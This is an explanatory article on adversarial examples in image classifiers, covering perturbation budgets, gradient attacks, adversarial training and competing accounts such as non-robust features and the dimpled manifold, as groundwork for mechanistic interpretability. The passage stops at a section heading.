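# Mechanistic interpretability of adversarial examples in image classifiers

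## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as a mechanistic explanation of one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small fixed limit, so that a classifier changes its answer while the true class stays the same. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and gives each possible class a score, called a logit; the class with the highest score is its answer. People often cannot see the alteration, and the network is sometimes highly confident in its wrong answer. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make such pictures with little computation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on the basic mechanism that makes these pictures work, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still treats the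 question as open.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Arbitrary inputs include adversarial examples, which are a hard test of any claim to understand a classifier.

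Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, to search for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image into a chosen wrong class. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise did much less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left 51% correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none. Some of the altered images also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks with other architectures or other training images.

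### The perturbation budget

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct class, $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. An attack on a correctly classified image succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the length of $\delta$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A targeted attack also requires the classifier to output one particular wrong class. The formula does not require the true class to stay the same. For that, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for classifiers built to withstand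 attack, relies on $\varepsilon$ being small enough that no change within the budget alters the image's true class.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 allows the red, green and blue values of every pixel to each change separately by up to 8. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since it cannot go below zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum change is about 0.031.

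Three image datasets recur in this field, and their usual ℓ∞ budgets differ considerably. The MNIST budget below comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets come from Croce and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | ℓ∞ budget (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 784 grey pixels each | 10 | 0.3 |
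| CIFAR-10 | low-resolution colour photographs | 10 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| ImageNet | more detailed colour photographs | 1,000 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

The perturbation budget for MNIST can be ten times that for CIFAR-10 because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a person can still read the digit when the perturbation turns many of them distinctly grey.

Under the ℓ2 norm, Croce and colleagues allow a perturbation of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which an attacker could use to move one colour value by half its range or to change the whole picture slightly. Limits in the two norms are therefore hard to compare. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, yet Mądry and colleagues remark that some MNIST perturbations of length 4.5 could already confuse a person.

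These budgets are conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. This objection matters for security but less for explaining the failure, since the network still misclassifies a picture that a person reads correctly.

### Gradient attacks

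The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the loss, which training reduces and which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, moving one less would not allow another to move more. If the loss were a linear function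 of the pixel values, no perturbation within the limit could raise it more.

Real networks bend, and one straight step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 120 and whose gradient is always positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there, because the projection turns 130 back into 128. A pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way can reverse direction, which is impossible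 in FGSM's single step. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point inside the budget and often repeat it from several such points.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. As Croce and colleagues stress, this gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed. Some defences raise the measured figure only by disrupting the gradients that the attack depends on, so the adversarial examples still exist but are harder to find.

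### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and FGSM images in equal parts, and the network's error on FGSM images of MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure overstates the method's benefit because it covers only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images adapt to that narrow set of perturbations and remain vulnerable to PGD.

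Their own version states the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is over perturbations of each image, and the outer minimum is over the weights, to keep the average loss low under the worst perturbations. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. The attack has to be rerun from scratch for every batch because each step changes the weights.

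Adversarial training produces what is called a robust model, but the model still makes errors under attack. On MNIST, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Later methods did better, but the leading CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues list, from March 2021, still failed on about a third of the images under attack.

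### Where a network is sensitive, and how it computes

Both attacks use the gradient but don't explain why it has the values it does. Saliency maps, the most familiar kind of explanation for image classifiers, have the same limitation. A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it matters to the classifier's answer, and the simplest version displays the gradient itself. It shows where a small change would move the output, but not what the network computes from those pixels or why a faint pattern across them should make it answer "ostrich".

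*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend neither on the model nor on its training data. One of its checks replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which uses a photograph of a bird, the plain gradient map changes a great deal, as it should, but a map that multiplies the gradient by the image keeps the bird's outline throughout, because the outline comes from the photograph. Another check trains a network on MNIST digits with random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a zero, even though the network could do no better than guess.

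So the plain gradient passes, but it still describes only the network's sensitivity at one image. An account of how the network computes has to describe what happens inside the network.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image so that the same pattern detector works at every position. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and mix information between them using learned attention weights. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, describes CLIP as a model that takes in an image and a caption and scores how well they match. The models also differ in size. A toy model is trained on synthetic data, a small model on simple images such as MNIST, and a large model at the scale of ImageNet or CLIP. CIFAR-10 networks fall between small and large.

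Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, one for each neuron. The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons are a point in $d$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and researchers usually model it as a direction in this space. The activations $h$ are then roughly a sum, $h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ measures how strongly that feature is present. This is a working assumption, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts fit it well and that in certain models others do not.

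A feature often shares a neuron with other features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional network for ImageNet, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and its activity is hard to interpret.

One proposed reason is superposition: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks trained on synthetic data really do this when each feature is rarely present. The cost is interference. To read off feature $j$, the network takes the inner product of the activations with $v_j$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result, for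 directions of length one, as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the unwanted part. For example, a two-dimensional layer can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings. If the second is also present at strength 1, the reading for the first drops to 0.5. Natural images seldom contain many features at once, which keeps these errors small, but an attacker can make images that would never occur in natural data.

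Toy-model studies measure superposition as features per dimension, the squared norm of the weight matrix divided by the number of hidden dimensions, which is 3/2 in the example. Real classifiers have the same shortage of dimensions at their output, where each class has its own direction for reading off its logit. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, reads ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. A layer is a bottleneck when it has fewer dimensions than the number of classes or features that must pass through it.

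A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that performs an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues found a curve-detecting circuit by reading the weights of InceptionV1, then rebuilt it by hand. Where neurons are polysemantic, researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder selects the directions and the amount of each, and its decoder adds them up. The SAE is trained to match the original activations with as few directions as possible, but the match is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which activations inside the language model GPT-4 were replaced with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, and performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the training compute.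 Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or a replacement part reproduces what the original network does.

### Three tests for an explanation

An explanation in terms of features and circuits can be as uninformative as a saliency map. Sharkey and colleagues criticise the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and they propose checking whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. For adversarial examples, this amounts to three requirements.

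1. The account predicts the successful perturbation from the weights or the representations.
2. Changing the proposed mechanism changes the network's vulnerability.
3. The account holds on models and images that nobody used to form it.

The prediction requirement is easy to meet trivially, since FGSM also calculates a perturbation from the weights. The prediction has to come from the proposed mechanism, so that someone who knew only the named features and their connections could say which way the pixels will move. Stevinson and colleagues did something like this in a toy model, where they derived the best perturbation from the class directions and compared it with what PGD found. But their network is linear, so the derived perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and agreement with PGD is almost guaranteed. The same comparison would be stronger evidence in a nonlinear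 network.

Intervening on a proposed mechanism tests whether it causes the vulnerability or is merely present in the network. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition, and robustness changed with it. They also did the reverse, using adversarial training to change robustness and then examining superposition. Their evidence for ResNet18, the large model in their study, is of this second kind. It is weaker support for the claim that superposition causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training changes many other things in a network, and any of them might explain the change in robustness.

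The requirement most often left unmet is that an explanation hold for new models and images. An attack that transfers to another kind of model does not show that the explanation also holds there, because the same image may fool two networks for different reasons. Toy and small models are attractive because a person can check every weight, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed only on them may fail elsewhere. Research on superposition has already produced a finding that does not hold in every network. If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition, and Gorton and Lewis saw that happen. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examined further networks and found that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

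## Do adversarial perturbations come from the data or from the network?

Any proposed mechanism has to account for four observations about adversarial perturbations.

- They exist for nearly every network trained in the ordinary way. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a convolutional network that classified 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack.
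- They look like noise to a person, though real noise of the same size seldom changes the answer.
- They transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used PGD to push CIFAR-10 images into chosen wrong classes of one ResNet18, and 52% of the attacks produced the same wrong class in a newly trained ResNet18.
- A new network can learn real classes from them, even when every image it trains on carries the wrong label.

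*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) concluded that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples more to the network, either to overfitting or to the shape of its decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes.

### Features that predict the label but are fragile

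Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do. For them it is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network represents it. They consider two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \, f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

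It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y \, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma = 0$. Suppose $f$ is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If a permitted perturbation can move $f$ by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.9 and the feature is robust. If it can move $f$ by up to 3, the worst-case average is −2 and the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class.

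Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because it rewards a feature only for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this mathematically for two classes with Gaussian distributions. As a small example, suppose each image consists of two measurements, with class averages at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second measurement predicts the class better because it varies so little. Used alone, it gives about 2% errors, against 16% for the first. The most accurate classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical image of the positive class then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by 0.2 reduces it to −3, so the image is misclassified. The classifier is vulnerable because a step that is small in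 pixel values can be large compared with the natural variation in the data, not because it has a defect that better training could remove.

### Two altered datasets

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and kept the training method the same.

They built their robust dataset from an adversarially trained network. For each training image $x$, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the logits. They then took a randomly chosen image, adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the label of $x$. The starting image's content is unrelated to that label, so only the features that the robust model uses should predict it. A new network trained normally on these images did well on the original test images and was far more robust than usual. When they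 repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the source, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

The gain in robustness is smaller under stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built robust datasets in the same way and tested the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With perturbations limited to 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, they report 12.4% robust accuracy in one case. Removing features from the data therefore helps, but it gives much less robustness than adversarial training.

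In the more famous experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a relabelled dataset. They picked a new class for each image, used a targeted attack to make an ordinary network predict that class, and saved the attacked image with the new class as its label. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, so a person sees an ordinary picture with the wrong label. In one version they picked the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as moving every class to the next one on the list. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the table below, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

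| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is surprising because the next-class rule gives every CIFAR-10 training image the wrong label. Every image labeled "horse" shows a frog, and every picture of a horse is labeled "ship". A network that relied on what the pictures show would classify every horse in the test set as a ship and score zero. The new network got 43.7% right, and it could only have learned about horses from the perturbations that had made the first network classify images as "horse".

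Random relabelling gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence, because visible features can leak into the result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, explain how in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), part of an exchange in the online journal *Distill*. In the earlier example, a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make its average correlation with the new label zero, but an attack that pushes the feature by 0.1 towards the new label raises the correlation to 0.1, and a network can learn from that small correlation. If the rule always swaps cats and dogs, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the visible feature still points to the wrong class. In a comment in the same exchange, Gabriel Goh confirmed that some leakage occurs with random labels.

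Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network is just copying the first, since the first network determined which perturbation went with which label. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but these would help it classify real test images only if they predicted the classes of real images. This answers the objection, but the experiment reveals only patterns that one network has already picked out of the data, and does not show that every learner would find them.

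The same idea explains why perturbations transfer between networks. If networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were most often fooled by attacks made on the ResNet-50. The account predicted this result, but with only five architectures it is suggestive at best.

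### Attacks that carry no class information

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples behave quite differently. He trained ten extra ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and looked for a perturbed image $x'$, within the usual budget, that minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term is small when the attacked network $f$ outputs the attacker's target class. The second is small when the ten other networks $f_i$ still output the correct class $y$. The search therefore avoids patterns that would make the other networks output the target class too. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD, but it transferred to a new ResNet18 only 0.8% of the time.

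Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a next-class rule. The table shows the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images, scored first against the true class and then against the class the rule assigns to the visible object.

| Attack used to make the training images | True class | Class given by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
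| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on images with his perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible objects to their assigned labels but learned almost nothing about the true classes. These perturbations fool one network but contain almost no class information.

He also built a dataset where vulnerability cannot come from fragile patterns in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the images, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to change its answer sharply between nearly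 identical images. Engstrom and colleagues add that the vulnerability does not appear without label noise or overfitting.

In their reply, they accept all of this. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that curing overfitting will therefore not remove the problem. They also see the failure to transfer as support for their view, since perturbations without useful features should neither transfer between networks nor help a network trained on them to classify ordinary images.

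Both sides are right about the perturbations they constructed, but Nakkiran's attack excludes shared patterns by design, so it can't be used to measure how much of an ordinary PGD perturbation consists of them. His PGD results are more direct evidence. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained with the fixed rule follow the perturbation more than the visible object. Nakkiran's ℓ2 results agree, with 33.2% for the perturbation and 27.3% for the object, but his ℓ∞ results favor the object, 40.4% to 23.7%. His ℓ2 budget of 2.5 was also five times that of Ilyas and colleagues. How much a network learns from perturbations evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

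Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on images that never occur. Every dataset then has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a dataset by finding that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose, but argue that their experiment is stricter. If a feature were a robust pattern with a useless fragile part attached, the attack would reverse only the useless part. A new network trained on labels assigned by the fixed rule would then learn the robust pattern with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

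### Are the patterns useful outside supervised training?

All these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They used three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise. They trained each kind of network on robust and non-robust images, made by the activation-matching procedure, and then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images.

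On CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across the self-supervised and supervised methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Non-robust features there kept 0.65 of normal accuracy under supervised learning but only 0.07 under contrastive learning, where robust features kept 0.78. Attacks transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

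The transfer result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations contain patterns that any good learner would find. The result on usefulness is weaker evidence against Ilyas and colleagues. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like the random picture it started from, which is unrelated to its label. A self-supervised network can meet its training objective by representing that visible content without representing the faint pattern, which leaves the linear classifier little information about the label. This could happen even if the pattern predicts the label well in natural photographs. Li and colleagues also did not repeat the relabelling experiment, which is the stronger evidence for useful non-robust features. They do show that the training objective helps determine which patterns in the data a network relies on.

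### Why mislabelled images can teach the right classes

For simple networks, there is a mathematical explanation of the relabelling result. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two classes, a network with one hidden layer, and training images whose inner products with each other are close to zero. After long training, the network's answer for an image $z$ is the sign of

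$$F(z) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, y_k \, \langle x_k, z \rangle ,$$

where the $x_k$ are the training images, the $y_k$ their labels and the $\lambda_k$ positive weights. The quickest way to change $F$ is to move along $v = \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k$. Every perturbation is therefore the training images of one class minus those of the other, scaled down to the budget.

A second network is then trained on the attacked images with random new labels. Its output depends on the sum of two terms. The first comes from the visible images and their new labels, and its contributions largely cancel because the labels are random. The second comes from the perturbations. An image with new label +1 has moved along $+v$ and one with new label −1 along $-v$, so label times perturbation is always the same vector and the contributions add up. This second term is proportional to $F$. With enough images, it dominates,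 and the second network makes the same predictions as the first, except on test images that closely resemble a few training images.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the condition on inner products and allow any data distribution. Their result instead requires very wide networks whose weights, unlike those of most image classifiers, hardly change from their random starting values during training. The perturbations are again weighted sums of the training images, plus a small remainder.

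This theory combines the two sides of the dispute, since the data supply the images in the sum and training determines their weights. But it fits real perturbations imperfectly. If the weights are similar, $v$ is close to the difference between two average pictures, which for photographs is a smooth blur, whereas perturbations found on ordinary deep networks look like noise. Results of this kind have also failed on real images before. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on simple Gaussian data even when an adversary's changes leave almost all of its training data mislabelled, but reports that this does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

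### The shape of the decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the same observations through geometry. Natural images lie on or near a surface, the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Training examples constrain the network only near this surface. In their account, training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole surface, then bends it into shallow dimples so that it passes on the correct side of each group of training images. The dimples can be shallow because the network's confidence changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the surface, so a short perpendicular step is enough to cross the boundary. Such a step looks like noise because it spreads over almost all the pixels and does not lead towards any natural image.

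Their account of the relabelling experiment is easiest to follow with heights. Suppose all natural images lie at height 0, and the network answers "cat" above its boundary and "guacamole" below it. The boundary runs at −1 beneath the cats and at +1 above the guacamoles. The attack moves the cats down to −2, where they are labelled "guacamole", and the guacamoles up to +2, where they are labelled "cat". A new network trained on the moved images and these labels has to put its boundary above the moved cats and below the moved guacamoles. If it again leaves a gap of 1 between the images and the boundary, its boundary runs at −1 where the cats were and at +1 where the guacamoles were, just as the first network's did. The new network therefore labels real cats at height 0 "cat" without using any pattern typical of cats.

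The model predicts that perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the image manifold. To check this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In one attack that made an 8 be classified as a 2, the part along the manifold blackened strokes to open the loops of the 8. In their examples, this part barely changed the logits, but the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the classification on its own. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger perturbations and made visible changes, such as painting an aeroplane to look like a bird.

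This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a space with many more dimensions than the surface, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to the surface. If the surface has a hundredth of the space's dimensions, a random direction has on average 99% of its squared length perpendicular to the surface. Most such directions do not fool the network, so a full explanation has to cover which ones do and why separately trained networks share them. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem. The autoencoder also makes it harder to distinguish their account from that of Ilyas and colleagues. It compresses images partly by discarding fine detail, so a faint, fine-grained pattern that predicts the class would count as off the surface. Shamir and colleagues associate the off-surface directions with non-robust features and call the two accounts complementary.

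Salvatore and colleagues give a newer geometric account, based on the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They start from random noise images, adjust each one until the network gives a chosen class more than 90% probability, and measure how many dimensions the resulting set of images fills. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set fills about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class fill about 10 by the same measure. They found similar gaps for an ImageNet classifier and for CLIP, where the region for a string of gibberish was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". If every class fills nearly all the dimensions of image space, any picture is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

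Some of this agreement may come from the method. In a fragile network, a noise image needs only a small adjustment to reach any class, so the adjusted images stay almost as spread out as the original noise. The measured dimension is then high because the network is fragile. Dimension alone also doesn't explain why the perturbations are so small. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, Salvatore and colleagues find that the squared distance from a random point to a full-dimensional region is about 50, which is a distance of about 7. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of only 1.7.

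### What is missing inside the network

The feature account and the dimpled manifold disagree about what adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a robust model relies on different features from an ordinary one, while Shamir and colleagues expect it to have nearly the same decision boundary with deeper dimples. Looking inside both networks could help to decide between the two accounts, but these studies describe images, accuracies and boundaries, and none identifies the neurons, directions or weights that respond to a perturbation. The activation-matching procedure comes closest, but it matches a whole layer at once, so it does not show which activations carry a fragile pattern or how earlier layers compute it. A decision boundary shows even less, because networks that compute differently can have the same boundary. Explanations that start from the network's parts include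 the claim that the network is too close to linear and Gorton and Lewis's view that superposition is responsible for adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation purely in terms of ears, tails and wheels will be easy to understand but will misdescribe how the classifier reaches its answer.

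## Can an attack be read from the weights of a small network?

The idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear is easiest to check on a classifier that is exactly linear. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and picks one class if the score $w^\top x + b$ is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. The best ℓ∞ attack is the step that FGSM takes, which here moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

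$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The attacker reverses $\delta$ to lower the score. The formula does not depend on the image, so the same perturbation is best against every image of a class, except at pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the change in the score as $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same as $n$ grows, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise does much less, because about half of its changes push the score the wrong way. If all 784 weights of an MNIST classifier have the same size, the attack changes the score by $784\,\varepsilon m$, while random noise of ±ε typically changes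 it by $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon m$, or $28\,\varepsilon m$. Training on noise therefore gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of ±ε to the training images of an MNIST network, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, almost as many as without the noise.

However, having many pixels does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose each pixel is replaced with four identical copies, and the classifier gives each copy a quarter of the original weight. The clean score and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ stay the same, so changing the answer takes the same ε. Extra pixels make the classifier more fragile only if $\lVert w \rVert_1$ grows faster than the clean score, which can happen when the classifier adds up many pixels that each carry little information about the class.

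Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images attacked with ε = 0.25. The weights are enough to predict this attack completely, but they don't make it intelligible, because the pattern of plus and minus signs that turns a 3 into a 7 looks unrelated to either digit to a person.

### Are deep networks linear enough?

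Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks fail for the same reason. Engineers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune more curved components, such as sigmoid units, to operate mostly in their nearly linear middle range. If this is right, an attack designed for a linear function, such as FGSM, should also work on a deep network. FGSM caused an error rate of 87.15% on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. They also report that switching to radial basis function networks, which are strongly nonlinear, reduces vulnerability, but averaging several ordinary models does not reduce it significantly.

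The success of FGSM shows only that the loss keeps rising for some distance along the gradient, not that it is linear throughout the budget. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image and found many separate maxima with almost equal losses, reached by perturbations at nearly right angles to each other. Some of these perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss. Larger perturbations also agreed less with the gradient. The linear explanation is therefore a good approximation for small budgets and a poor one for large budgets such as 0.3 on MNIST, although FGSM alone still cut the accuracy of their ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

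The explanation also starts from the gradient and leaves out how a deep network comes to have it. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, but the gradient of a deep network is a product of many layers' weights and changes from image to image depending on which neurons are active.

### Fewer pixels per component

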